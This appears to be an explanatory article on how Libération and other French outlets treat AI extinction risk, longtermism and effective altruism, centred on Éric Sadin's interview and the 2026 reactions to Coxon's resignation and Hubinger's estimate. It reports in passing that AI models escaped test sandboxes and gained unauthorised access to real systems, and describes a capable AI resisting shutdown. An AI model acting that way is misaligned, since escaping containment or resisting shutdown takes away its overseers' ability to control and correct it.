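# Libération on AI doom, longtermism and the ideology of Silicon Valley

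## The newspaper and the ideas in dispute

Libération is a left-wing French daily newspaper based in Paris. In October 2025 it published an interview with the essayist Éric Sadin, part of a wider French debate about artificial intelligence and the people who build it. Much of that debate concerns ideas that developed among Oxford philosophers and in Silicon Valley: that AI could wipe out humanity, that decisions made now should give great weight to people who will live in the far future, and that calculation can show where money and work do the most good. Supporters see these ideas as the result of taking ethics seriously, while many critics on the left see them as an ideology that suits billionaires.

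### Libération

Jean-Paul Sartre, Serge July and a handful of others published the first issue of Libération on 3 February 1973, in the wake of the May 1968 protests. The early paper was far left. Everyone from the editor to the janitor earned the same salary, and the founders refused both advertising and outside investors. They began accepting both in the early 1980s, by which time the paper's politics had moved towards the centre-left. It belongs to no party. Nieman Reports' *France's Independent Press Fights Back* places it with L'Humanité on the left of the traditional press, with Le Monde in the centre and Le Figaro on the right. The ownership monitor media-ownership.eu calls it the leading left-wing daily.

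In 2020 Libération moved from a billionaire's telecoms group to a non-profit structure, and Digiday reported that all profits would go to charities such as Reporters Without Borders. But the paper was losing money. Trends MENA put its loss on ordinary operations at 12.3 million euros in 2020 and 7.9 million in 2021. The Czech billionaire Daniel Kretinsky then agreed to lend it 14 million euros, and his foundation promised another million to the endowment fund that is the paper's majority owner, according to The Sun's *Czech billionaire throws lifeline to French leftist daily*. The most detailed later account is *Kretinsky, le sauveteur providentiel de Libération* (2024) by OJIM, a partisan media watchdog. It gives an interest rate of 4%, a repayment date that has slipped from 2026 to 2028, and a further loan of 12 to 14 million euros from a Kretinsky company. These loans make Kretinsky a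 creditor of the paper, not its owner. Acrimed's *Pétition : Dégageons les capitalistes des médias !* listed his French titles in June 2026, including Marianne and Elle but not Libération.

About 11.9 million people a month read Libération in print or online, or 21.6% of the population aged 15 and over, according to 366's *Résultats audiences presse* (2026). Le Figaro reaches 24.2 million and Le Monde 21 million. The survey counts as a reader anyone who opened the paper, its site or its app at least once in thirty days. ACPM's *OneNext & OneNext Global S1 2026* (2026) warns that a change in recruitment rules out strict comparison with earlier years. Paid circulation in France was only about 76,500 in 2020. Online, the paper averaged 34.4 million visits a month in 2025, fourth among the national dailies in ACPM's *Les tendances des médias numériques en 2025* (2026). That is very roughly three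 visits per reader per month. Someone who visits that often, probably on a phone, may well remember a headline about AI without ever noticing what kind of article it belonged to.

### Whose view an article expresses

Whether an article shows what Libération thinks about AI depends largely on what kind of article it is. In a news report, a staff journalist describes what happened and attributes opinions to the people who hold them. A wire story comes from an agency such as Agence France-Presse, which sells the same text to many papers, so it reveals little about Libération beyond the decision to run it. In a feature, the reporter has more freedom to choose the scenes and experts, and usually offers an interpretation, which is the reporter's own rather than the paper's.

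The opinions in an interview belong to the guest, as Sadin's did in October 2025. Editors choose whom to invite, the journalist chooses the questions, and the headline is often a line from the guest's answers, so it is easy to mistake the piece for the paper's verdict. An outside author writes and signs a *tribune*, the French equivalent of an op-ed. Libération has long printed people from many political camps in its opinion pages. A run of tribunes all on one side would be some evidence of the editors' tastes, but a single tribune or interview shows only that they found it worth printing.

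Libération states its own positions in its editorials. One from 10 April 2026, *L’IA braque les banques et c’est tout un système qui risque le découvert* (roughly, "AI is robbing the banks, and the whole system risks an overdraft"), concerned automation in banking. Its summary describes AI as a convenient excuse for cutting staff and warns of discrimination and errors from biased algorithms. These are present harms to employees and customers. The editorial is better evidence of the paper's view on AI than interviews are, but a single piece about banks does not establish its position on human extinction.

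### Existential risk and effective altruism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term *existential risk* for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a collapse. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the example of a dictatorship like the one in *1984*. A war that killed billions would not meet the definition if the survivors could eventually rebuild.

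That exclusion angers critics. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, attacks the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill for asking whether global heating would kill everybody or "only" billions. It singles out MacAskill's "best guess" that some people would live through fifteen degrees of warming. The complaint is partly about tone, but it also has substance, because judging catastrophes by whether they cause extinction gives lower priority to those that don't.

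Most people who use the term put engineered pathogens and advanced AI at the top of the list. The worry about AI is that companies will build very powerful systems without knowing how to make them behave as intended. Programmers can switch off an ordinary program that misbehaves and look for the bug. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent that, and might kill people to do so. The *AI safety movement* consists of the researchers, organisations and campaigners who work to prevent such a catastrophe.

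Many of them, though far from all, came to the problem through *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. Ord and MacAskill founded it, and it took its name in 2011. Its early causes were poverty in the global South and the treatment of animals in factory farms. Its more unusual advice included "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. In 2012 MacAskill recommended this to an MIT undergraduate, Sam Bankman-Fried, who later ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

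French readers were still getting introductions to effective altruism in late 2026. In *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?*, published in the review Le Grand Continent, Puel (2026) asks how a method for evaluating anti-poverty programmes ended up in the service of AI giants. Puel points to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which had recently gone public and might, by TechCrunch's estimate, steer up to 156 billion dollars into philanthropy. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has close ties to effective altruists, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps govern the company. The personal ties are evidence of influence, but the trust's name, which Puel presents as an echo of longtermism, is much weaker evidence.

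### The longtermist calculation

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. It grew out of effective altruism, and Ord defended it in a 2020 book and MacAskill in a 2022 one. The case for it depends mainly on two claims. The first, a factual claim, is that humanity has reached an unusually dangerous and promising moment, in which it could destroy itself or go on to flourish for a very long time. The second, a moral claim, is that an additional person with a good enough life makes the world better, even if that person will be born in ten thousand years.

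With both in place, a short multiplication gives striking results. Suppose that the future could hold a trillion people, and that some project would cut the probability of extinction by one in a million. The expected value of the project, meaning its benefit weighted by the chance that the benefit occurs, is

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives.

The project will very probably change nothing, but its potential benefit is so large that its calculated expected value is ten times that of a malaria programme certain to save 100,000 people.

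The result depends almost entirely on counting the trillion future people. Many people feel that morality is about how well lives go and that the number of lives is neutral in itself, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. Anyone who holds it will leave the unborn out of the calculation and count only the roughly eight billion people alive today. One millionth of eight billion is 8,000, so the malaria programme wins easily.

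The one-in-a-million figure is also shaky, because nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of extinction. If the true figure were one in a trillion, the project would be worth a single life. A bigger imagined future can always make up for a smaller chance, so anyone who used the formula without restraint could justify putting a far-fetched project ahead of any ordinary good deed. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Brennan says that longtermist philosophers mostly treat it as an unwelcome paradox and look for a solution.

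*The toxic ideology of longtermism* raises a harsher objection, that stakes this large would justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions in the near term. The essay concedes that not all longtermists contemplate this, but says that even those who oppose it offer few safeguards. It also cites a gentler opponent, Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism. Singer doubts that the present is such a special moment. He argues that if it is, helping people out of poverty and into school is about as likely as anything else to improve the future, and that this help will have done good even if it isn't.

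People can worry about AI without any of this arithmetic. A 1% chance that AI would kill everyone within a few decades would mean an expected 80 million deaths among people alive now, which is ample reason to act even for someone who cares nothing for future generations. Brennan points out that people who fear AI generally expect the dangerous systems well before 2100. In Brennan's view, "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", because whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction in thirty years.

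That goes slightly too far, because longtermism does matter when the probability of extinction is tiny, or when the question is how much people should sacrifice now for a small gain in safety. At 1% or 10%, though, the dispute is about whether the estimate is right, and refuting longtermism wouldn't affect the estimate. The *distraction argument*, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, has a similar limit. It applies readily to a philosophy that counts trillions of unborn people, but to use it against someone who expects to be killed by AI, a critic would first have to show that the danger is remote.

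### TESCREAL

Critics often treat these beliefs as parts of one larger ideology. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the label *TESCREAL* for seven linked beliefs that they say drive the development of AI. All but the last two definitions below follow Brennan, a critic of the label.

| Letters | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should develop and use technologies that enhance humans, with much longer lives, new senses or sharper minds |
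| E | Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind |
| S | Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future |
| C | Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| R | Rationalism | A community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason and decide |
| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should guide money and work to where they do the most good |
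| L | Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time |

The list includes a prediction (singularitarianism), a moral view (longtermism) and a group of people (rationalism, in this sense). A person can accept any of them without the rest, and people disagree about whether the label explains anything.

### Elon Musk and MacAskill's book

Musk became part of the discussion of longtermism largely by recommending a book. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 with a great deal of publicity. The New Yorker profiled MacAskill, Time advertised its review on the front cover, and he was a guest on The Daily Show. Musk endorsed the book that month. Until then longtermism had been influential in Silicon Valley and at elite universities but little known elsewhere, and many newcomers learned early on that Musk approved of it.

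Then, in November, FTX went bankrupt. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud, and his association with the movement damaged it far more than Musk's had. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* recounts that journalists began to describe longtermists as people who got rich by flattering their donors' techno-utopian fantasies. The movement's ties to FTX are documented. MacAskill advised the company's charitable Future Fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another group he advises. Musk's endorsement is much weaker evidence of a connection. It shows that Musk liked the book, or wanted to be seen liking it, but not whether longtermism has ever guided a decision at one of his companies.

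## The criticism printed in Libération

Libération published the interview with Éric Sadin on pages 16 and 17 of its weekend issue of 18 and 19 October 2025, in the ideas section. Sadin, a French philosopher who has published critical books on digital technology since 2009, had a new one out, *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The Desert of Ourselves"). He fears that people will stop thinking, writing and creating for themselves because machines will do it for them. The conversation is dark, but human extinction, longtermism, effective altruism and Musk never come up.

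### How the paper introduced him

In Libération, the journalists Matthieu Écoiffier and Jean-Christophe Féraud introduced Sadin as a thinker whom some regard as a prophet of doom and others as an uncannily perceptive whistleblower. They leaned towards the admirers, calling his book a powerful critique, and the summary beside the headline described it as incisive and well documented. They also asked what will remain for humanity "when" people hand all learning and creation over to machines, which assumes that people will do so.

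Libération put eight questions to Sadin and didn't challenge him in any of them. It asked what rupture generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or music on request) had caused, which assumes that there was one. In other questions it picked out a phrase from the book and invited him to explain it. Newspapers usually interview authors this way, and it is a good way to find out what a book argues, but it gave readers no objections to Sadin's argument.

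The timing also makes the interview look fairly routine. L'Échappée published Sadin's *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* on 3 October 2025. In its promotional sheet, the publisher predicted that "all the media" would cover the release, and listed Le Monde, Le Figaro and France Inter alongside Libération. Since it expected coverage even from the conservative Le Figaro, the interview is weak evidence of Libération's own view of AI.

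### ChatGPT as a turning point

Sadin dates the change to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He told Libération that for two centuries machines had taken over physical operations and, more recently, some cognitive ones. Now they were taking over tasks that had called on people's intellectual and creative faculties. He calls the event "anthropological" rather than one more step in automation because he considers the ability to put thoughts into words an essential human attribute.

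His evidence comes mainly from schools. He says that teachers no longer understand the point of their work and that crowds of pupils have given up writing. Since writing helps to form thought, he argues, a pupil who lets a chatbot write an essay also misses the thinking. This is plausible, and probably his most persuasive point, but he gives no figures on how many pupils have stopped writing or how much worse they reason as a result.

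Sadin used to think differently. According to Sébastien Navarro's review in À contretemps, *L’IA et les chimpanzés du futur* (2026), Sadin denied in his 2018 book on AI that the technology was an anthropological rupture, and argued that it was helping to bring about the end of politics by removing the need for people to deliberate. Écoiffier and Féraud presented the book as the start of the same critique and didn't mention the change. It was reasonable for him to change his mind, especially as the text generators of 2018 couldn't write a decent school essay, but they could usefully have asked him about it.

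Navarro admires the book but thinks Sadin sometimes idealises the humanist past. The old schoolroom of chalk and blackboards passed on knowledge, Navarro writes, but it also imposed barracks discipline. Some teachers under the Third Republic gave their pupils rulers to use as rifles, to instil patriotism. Anyone assessing what pupils lose because of AI should compare today's classrooms with schools as they really were.

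### Machine-made language

Sadin's most technical claim is that a chatbot chooses each word by selecting the one that has most often followed the previous word in past usage, so it tends to repeat what people have already said. Humans, he says, speak by association, each person connecting ideas differently, and nobody knows exactly what they are about to say. He thinks freedom in language lies in this unpredictability. He calls the machine's output "thanatologos", a language of death, and foresees "hordes" of people who have lost the power of speech.

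This description fits a much cruder program than ChatGPT. A program that looked only at the last word and picked its most common successor would soon repeat itself, writing something like "of the same time of the same time". A modern language model calculates a probability for every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word) from all the text that came before, which may run to many pages. Most passages of even twenty words have never occurred before, so the model can't rely on a record of what usually follows them and has to generalise from patterns it learned in training. Companies then train it further, for example on which answers people prefer.

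So the mechanism doesn't imply that a chatbot can only repeat the past. The contrast with human unpredictability is also weak, because chatbots usually pick at random among the more likely words, and neither the user nor the manufacturer knows in advance which word it will be.

A more modest version of the argument holds up. If hundreds of millions of people get their letters, essays and speeches from the same few systems, and those systems favour typical phrasing, writing could become more uniform. That would be a loss even if each text were good. Researchers could measure this by comparing the variety of people's writing before and after they start using a chatbot. Sadin offers no such comparison, but treats the "lugubrious" uniformity as already on its way.

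### Linguistic capitalism

Sadin calls the business side of this "linguistic capitalism". Chatbots talk to people as well as writing for them. He told Libération that these systems will interpret how people express themselves to find the words most likely to move them, mainly to get them to buy things. If a man tells a chatbot that he has slept badly since his divorce, which an ordinary shop assistant wouldn't know, the chatbot could recommend an expensive mattress or a holiday in exactly the tone that works on someone lonely.

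Sadin says companies want to sell subscriptions worldwide to machines that speak in people's place, and to create an intimate, continuous bond between each person and an artificial "oracle" that offers guidance on everything. He doesn't distinguish these aims from steering purchases, but the incentives differ. A company funded by subscriptions earns the same whether or not the man buys the mattress, so its incentive is to keep him as a customer. A company that sells advertising or takes a commission has a direct reason to influence what he buys. Sadin gives no example of a chatbot steering a purchase, so this part of his argument is a prediction about how companies will make money.

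His argument about the bond itself is stronger. People already use chatbots as "psychological coaches", he points out, and he says that some of these relationships have led to suicides. He names no case, and it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death. Still, a company could do this kind of damage even if it planned to sell nothing beyond the subscription. The interview's headline, "AI is the Trojan horse of the renunciation of ourselves", comes from this answer. It means that people let the machines in because they were practical and gave up part of themselves in the process.

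Sadin also worries that soon nobody will be able to tell where an image came from or what kind of thing it is, and he says that a society without common points of reference becomes more violent. His example is a video of Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu in a Gaza remade as a "new Riviera". Few viewers can have mistaken that video for real footage, but Sadin is bothered that such images make an outlandish idea imaginable even to people who know they are fake. Labels on AI-generated images would do little to prevent that effect.

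### Work

The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote of "creative destruction", in which new technologies destroy some jobs and create others. Sadin thinks this cycle is over. He says that more than 70% of the world's jobs are in services and that most of these require intellectual and creative abilities. AI can do a growing share of this work faster and, in time, more cheaply. Farm workers could move to factories and factory workers to offices, but Sadin sees no fourth sector for office workers to move to.

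The 70% figure fits rich countries such as France. Worldwide, services account for roughly half of jobs, and many of those involve cleaning, driving, cooking or looking after someone. But the argument depends on whether machines could also do whatever new jobs appear, not on the exact figure. Nobody can name the next sector, but that proves little, since few farm workers in 1900 could have named the jobs their grandchildren would do. If AI could learn the new tasks as quickly as the old ones, and do them for less, the new jobs would go to machines as well.

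Sadin says in his answer about language that the machine mostly repeats what has already happened. A few questions later, he says it threatens literary translators, composers, photographers and most of the world's office staff. These claims are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if most paid work, including most creative work, were itself repetition, but that would be a bleak concession for a defender of human singularity. Écoiffier and Féraud didn't raise the problem.

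### A different fear from extinction

One chapter of the book is titled "L'Anhumanité", which Sadin uses to mean the moment in history when people intervene less and less in the course of events. This is milder than the meaning the interviewers suggested, a world that excludes humans. In Sadin's account people are still alive, and billions of them find that AI makes life easier and keeps them entertained.

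Unlike the AI safety movement, Sadin worries about chatbots that work exactly as their makers intend, such as one that writes a good essay when a student asks for it. Making AI reliably obedient would not reassure him and might make matters worse, since people rely more on an assistant they can trust. Likewise, people who kept writing and making music themselves would be no safer from an AI with the wrong goals.

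The two fears partly overlap, because existential risk includes a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, and Sadin thinks the loss of human faculties could be permanent. In a passage Navarro quotes in À contretemps, Sadin writes that once people start to abandon some of their attributes, the process becomes irreversible, except on the margins, where determined individuals and groups hold out. If he were right, a comfortable but useless humanity might well count as an existential catastrophe.

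He says the loss is irreversible but offers little argument for it. An adult who has stopped writing can start again, and a school can decide to teach without chatbots. Recovery would be much harder after a generation or two in which almost nobody had learned to write, but people would have a good deal of time to notice the problem before then.

Navarro adds an example from his own village. A council employee who looks after the green spaces was happily planning the educational panels for a future arboretum when his superior told him to drop it, because AI would do the job faster and much better. The man kept his job but lost the part he enjoyed, which is close to what Sadin fears. But his boss, not he, made the decision, so a headline about "the renunciation of ourselves" misplaces the blame, at least here.

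### Who Sadin blames

Sadin calls it simplistic to describe the AI industry as "technofascism", as some critics do. He told Libération that fascism is a century old and involves an authoritarian state that imposes a single order. Today he sees a coalition of interests, in which technology companies want profits, politicians believe that digital innovation is the future of capitalism, businesses and public bodies want to cut costs, and billions of users want convenience and distraction. He thinks it childish to blame only the "big bad wolves" of tech.

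Sadin says that companies build these systems with the "sole" aim of making money, which leaves almost no room for the TESCREAL explanation. That is a strong claim, and he offers no evidence about what the companies' founders believe. The criticism in the publisher's sheet for Sadin is a little broader and covers the views of engineers as well as the limitless ambition of the tech "empire".

According to Navarro, the book also traces the problem to utilitarianism, which he describes as judging a public policy only by what it is supposed to bring in. This is the closest Sadin comes to effective altruism, but the connection is weak. Sadin is criticizing employers and governments for calculating how to save money, whereas effective altruists use calculation to save more lives.

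### The counter-summit of February 2025

When France hosted a world summit on AI in Paris in February 2025, Sadin organised a simultaneous "counter-summit" in the city. He told Libération that the official event was a propagandist religious "mass". At the counter-summit, private- and public-sector employees, journalists and people from the cultural professions testified about AI in their work. He says they revealed a widespread cynicism in which people are only an accounting variable. He recalls an intense day and a large crowd but gives no attendance figure.

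Sadin admits that the enthusiasm collapsed afterwards. He therefore ended the book with a practical guide containing seven demands and seven types of action. He gives people two or three years from October 2025, until late 2027 or 2028, to insist on a say in how AI enters their lives. After that, he believes, automation will be too well established to reverse. Navarro doubts that Sadin still has much faith in the demands.

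### Other pieces in Libération

Few other Libération pieces on these questions turned up. One is Julien Malaurent's opinion piece of 18 November 2025, *Avec l’AI Act, l’Europe ne doit pas renoncer à réguler* ("With the AI Act, Europe must not give up on regulating"). The AI Act is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, and Malaurent works on information systems at the French business school ESSEC. The title shows that he favours regulation, but not whether he is worried about harms such as biased recruitment software, about catastrophic risks, or about both.

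The other is the April 2026 editorial about AI in banking, which shares Sadin's concern for employees. Sadin doesn't make the distraction argument, and it doesn't appear in the editorial's summary. Both discuss other harms and don't mention extinction. Someone could do that and think extinction is a fantasy, think it is a serious danger, or never have given it much thought.

General searches for longtermism, MacAskill, extinction risk and Musk found no article on Libération's website, but this is only weak evidence that the newspaper published none. It very probably covered the fall of FTX, the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and his return within days. It will also have reported on the Paris summit and on Musk's months in the Trump administration. That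 coverage may include articles that take extinction risk seriously and others that dismiss it.

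## How other French publications argue the question

In the autumn of 2026, much of the French press responded to the news that a researcher had quit Anthropic in alarm and that one of the company's senior scientists had put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than one in ten. Because the publications were reacting to the same events, their positions are easier to compare than usual, and they don't divide neatly into left and right.

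### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was referring to AI that exceeds human abilities and can design and train its own successors. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

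Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon called AI companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under. He didn't accuse anyone of faking it. He said researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, adds that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but didn't believe any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

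Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), replied within a day. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. His own estimate of the probability was above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He considered the risk from current models low.

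The 10% figure is a personal judgement, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate the odds, as an insurer does with house fires. Hubinger knows the state of the research at Anthropic far better than an outsider does, so his alarm deserves some weight. But people who already fear AI are more likely to go into alignment, so alignment researchers' opinions aren't a fair sample of expert opinion.

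Hubinger's estimate also changed slightly when it was reported in French. In *« L’IA pourrait tous nous tuer »*, published in Journal du Geek, Olivier (2026) reported a risk of more than 10% that AI would "threaten" human existence within ten years. This is a weaker claim than Hubinger's, because AI could threaten human existence without ending it.

The two men's posts drew more attention than they would have a year earlier. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. At the end of July, more than 1,000 people in the industry had called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that a few days after Hubinger's reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies and countries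 to cooperate to pace AI development.

### The argument that fear serves the industry

Thibault Prévost was among the first French critics to respond, in a mid-September column for the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images. *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026) has a subtitle that translates as "anatomy of a journalistic failure". Its summary lists a computer hack by a "civilisation" of machines, the apocalyptic prophecy of a "whistleblower" (his quotation marks) and some probabilities of extinction. Prévost calls the week another great moment of media panic that delights the industry.

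His main target is the press, and the charge fits some articles better than others. In *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA*, published on the technology site Numerama, Baba Aissa (2026) put "gambling with our lives" in quotation marks and attributed the accusation to Coxon. That is ordinary reporting, because it is news when a senior Anthropic scientist says his company's technology might kill everyone, whether or not he is right. A journalist fails readers by presenting the opinion as fact, or by giving the 10% without explaining that it is one man's estimate.

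The union magazine NVO went further on 1 October with Clément Pouré's article *Pourquoi l’IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026) ("Why AI won't kill us all within 10 years"). The title is almost a direct reply to Hubinger. Pouré says that research has repeatedly refuted the belief that AI will kill us all within ten years, which is a strong claim about a forecast made only three weeks earlier. He also says the belief lets the tech giants steer democratic debate and influence regulation of their industry.

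These two claims are independent. A company can profit from a true warning, just as a firm that sells flood barriers profits from accurate flood forecasts. Showing that the companies benefit would therefore be a reason to check their warnings carefully, but it wouldn't refute them, so Pouré needs the research to do that.

Blast, an independent news site founded by the journalist Denis Robert, published the fullest version of the argument on 22 October. In *IA : à qui profite la peur de la fin du monde ?*, Benoit (2026) asks who profits from fear of the end of the world, and finds three benefits for the industry. Fear attracts investors, presumably because they expect a technology powerful enough to end civilisation to be very profitable. It lets the AI giants write the rules that govern them. And, according to what is called the distraction argument, it makes people forget the damage AI already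 does by consuming energy and threatening jobs.

Benoit calls existential risk "deliberately vague". That is a fair complaint about a lot of talk on the subject, but Hubinger was fairly specific about the outcome (everyone dead), the period (ten years) and the odds. He was vague about how it would happen.

Benoit also groups together engineers who quit, bosses who ask for guard-rails and billionaires who quote the Apocalypse, although they want different things. An executive who asks for rules may hope to help draft them. Coxon had given up his job and wanted governments to step in because he didn't trust any company to do this alone. Fortune reports that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful, and that Coxon denied his was a "marketing stunt". Both companies were preparing to go public at the time, so the suspicion was natural.

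### Danger to democracy

Jean Lou Fourquet and Jean Cattan took another line in an op-ed published on 2 October by Synth, a site about the politics of technology. *La véritable I.A.pocalypse ?* (Fourquet and Cattan, 2026) warns that the true dangers of AI are its threats to democracies. The full title translates as "The real AI-pocalypse? Our souls served on a platter", which is close in spirit to Sadin's warning about people renouncing themselves.

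Franzen takes a similar view in the American outlet VentureBeat. He worries less about AI killing all of humanity than about some people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. This position is easier to defend than Pouré's because it doesn't require proof that extinction is impossible. Those who hold it need only think that the political danger is more likely or closer.

But calling one danger the "real" one doesn't eliminate the other. If AI let a government read every message and predict every protest, that wouldn't show whether a more capable system would obey its makers. The two dangers also overlap at the extreme, since a permanent dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. Coxon's proposal also depends on democracy, because he wants governments to intervene, and a government that tech companies can easily manipulate is unlikely to restrain them.

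### Contre Attaque and the "oligarchs"

On the radical left, Contre Attaque reacted very differently from Blast. Its article *Fin du monde* (2026), published on 9 September, carries a headline saying that AI systems are already out of control. *Fin du monde* treats near-term extinction as a serious prospect and says it is in the hands of a few tech "oligarchs", with no control or debate. The site files the piece under "Capitalism".

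Contre Attaque relies on the word of insiders, saying that thousands of AI researchers and developers share this view, not just some nebulous anti-tech group. It then lists warning signs from 2026. Anthropic's head of safety measures resigned in February, saying the world was in peril. OpenAI dissolved a team responsible for keeping its systems under human control. Models escaped from "sandboxes", the sealed environments in which companies test them.

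The list also includes quite different things, such as autonomous drones in Ukraine and the Pentagon's unrestricted use of AI models. A drone that kills the people its operators want dead is working as intended. That may be an atrocity, but it isn't the loss of control that worries Hubinger, and better alignment wouldn't prevent it. Contre Attaque also cites a King's College London study in which AI systems used nuclear weapons in 95% of conflicts, but doesn't mention that the conflicts were simulated.

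The headline also exaggerates. In the passage the article quotes, Coxon says that things *could* be out of control by the end of 2027, in some of the most extreme scenarios. Elsewhere the article weakens its own case by cutting a quotation short. It quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic is doing its best, and mocks the idea of trusting billionaires and tech employees who take themselves for gods. It leaves out the rest of the sentence, in which Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan for superintelligence. That admission would have suited the article far better than the sarcasm.

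The French left is divided on the risk of extinction from AI, even though Blast, NVO and Contre Attaque blame much the same people. They disagree about how to treat warnings from insiders. Contre Attaque finds the danger more credible when the people building AI fear it, because they know the technology and might be expected to defend it. Benoit and Pouré distrust the warnings because the industry issuing them stands to gain from them. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders reasoned as Contre Attaque did. He pointed out that the people building AI admit the danger, and promised a bill to pause its development.

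Contre Attaque writes of billionaires who think they are gods, which makes the problem sound like one of character. Coxon described a race in which people who see the danger still feel unable to stop. By his account, replacing the current bosses with more modest ones wouldn't help much unless something also slowed their competitors.

### Criticism from the right

The conservative magazine Causeur published Orlowski's attack on effective altruism, *L'opium des puissants* ("The opium of the powerful"), on 15 August 2026, more than three weeks before Coxon resigned. Orlowski (2026) derides the movement as a "neo-morality" of the Excel spreadsheet and says it has helped tech gurus gain influence over a great many people, including heads of state.

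His example is a choice between a child and a Picasso, in which the effective altruist sacrifices the child, saves the painting, sells it and gives the money to charity. If the painting sold for, say, 50 million euros, and a charity could save a life with 5,000 euros' worth of mosquito nets, the money would save 10,000 lives. Most people would still save the child, and would think something was wrong with anyone who had to do this calculation first.

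This is a good objection to the view that only the total number of lives matters. It is weaker against someone who only wants to give part of a salary to the charity that saves the most people, since no child burns to death as a result. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* made a related complaint from the left, that large enough numbers can justify almost any means. Hostility to effective altruism therefore extends well beyond the left, and both sides use much the same argument here.

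Although Orlowski dislikes the movement, Causeur also published a piece that doesn't dismiss the fear of AI. In *Y a-t-il un pilote dans l’IA?*, an article on the autumn's events published on 15 October, Jeremy Stubbs (2026) describes leading figures in Silicon Valley resigning because AI is becoming ever more autonomous, to the point, they say, of being able to kill humanity. He attributes the claim to them but doesn't call it a sales pitch. He sees China as the obstacle to slowing down, because Americans would have to give up first place. Coxon describes a similar race between companies.

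A reader could consistently accept both articles, since nothing about the child and the Picasso bears on whether a machine will follow instructions.

Boulevard Voltaire, another site on the right, published a different kind of warning in a book review on 11 September. Lombard (2026), in *L'IA vous inquiète ?*, tells readers who worry about AI that they are quite right. He writes that its productivist and transhumanist promises hide a "dehumanising monster" that people must urgently resist. Apart from the monster image, his argument is close to Sadin's.

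### Le Grand Continent's explanation

On 27 November the review Le Grand Continent published an interview with Antonin Broi about effective altruism. It takes about 32 minutes to read, against four for Pouré's article in NVO. Puel begins with the reputation the movement acquired through Sam Bankman-Fried, who used its virtuous image to hide financial misconduct, and then says readers need to look beyond that reputation. The article sets out to explain the movement's economic, mathematical and philosophical origins, and how longtermism grew out of it.

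One reason for the interest was an October issue of The Economist, which put effective altruism on its cover and called it the most important idea of the century. The magazine also gave MacAskill space to reply, which suggests that the coverage wasn't all flattering. The Economist could call the idea important because of its influence without endorsing it. Puel's other evidence is also about influence, including a public benefit fund that is to receive 5% of Anthropic's shares.

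Le Grand Continent isn't always neutral, since Puel's opening question assumes that effective altruism now serves the giants of AI. Coxon's resignation doesn't fit this assumption well, because one of those giants had just lost a researcher and a great deal of good publicity to the fear of extinction that effective altruists helped to spread. But the same ideas may have helped Anthropic recruit him, since he joined believing it was more cautious than OpenAI.

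### Where Libération fits

Libération's interview with Sadin, Malaurent's tribune and the editorial on banking all appeared between October 2025 and April 2026, so none of them responds to Coxon or Hubinger. The editorial shares Benoit's concern about jobs, but its summary doesn't accuse anyone of using talk of apocalypse to hide the layoffs. Sadin's fears are closest to those of Fourquet and Cattan on the left and Lombard on the right, but he was a guest and wasn't speaking for the paper. Libération takes neither side in these three pieces on the question that divided Blast from Contre Attaque, which was whether to believe the people who build AI when they say it could kill everyone.

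## The case for the AI safety movement and the points of disagreement

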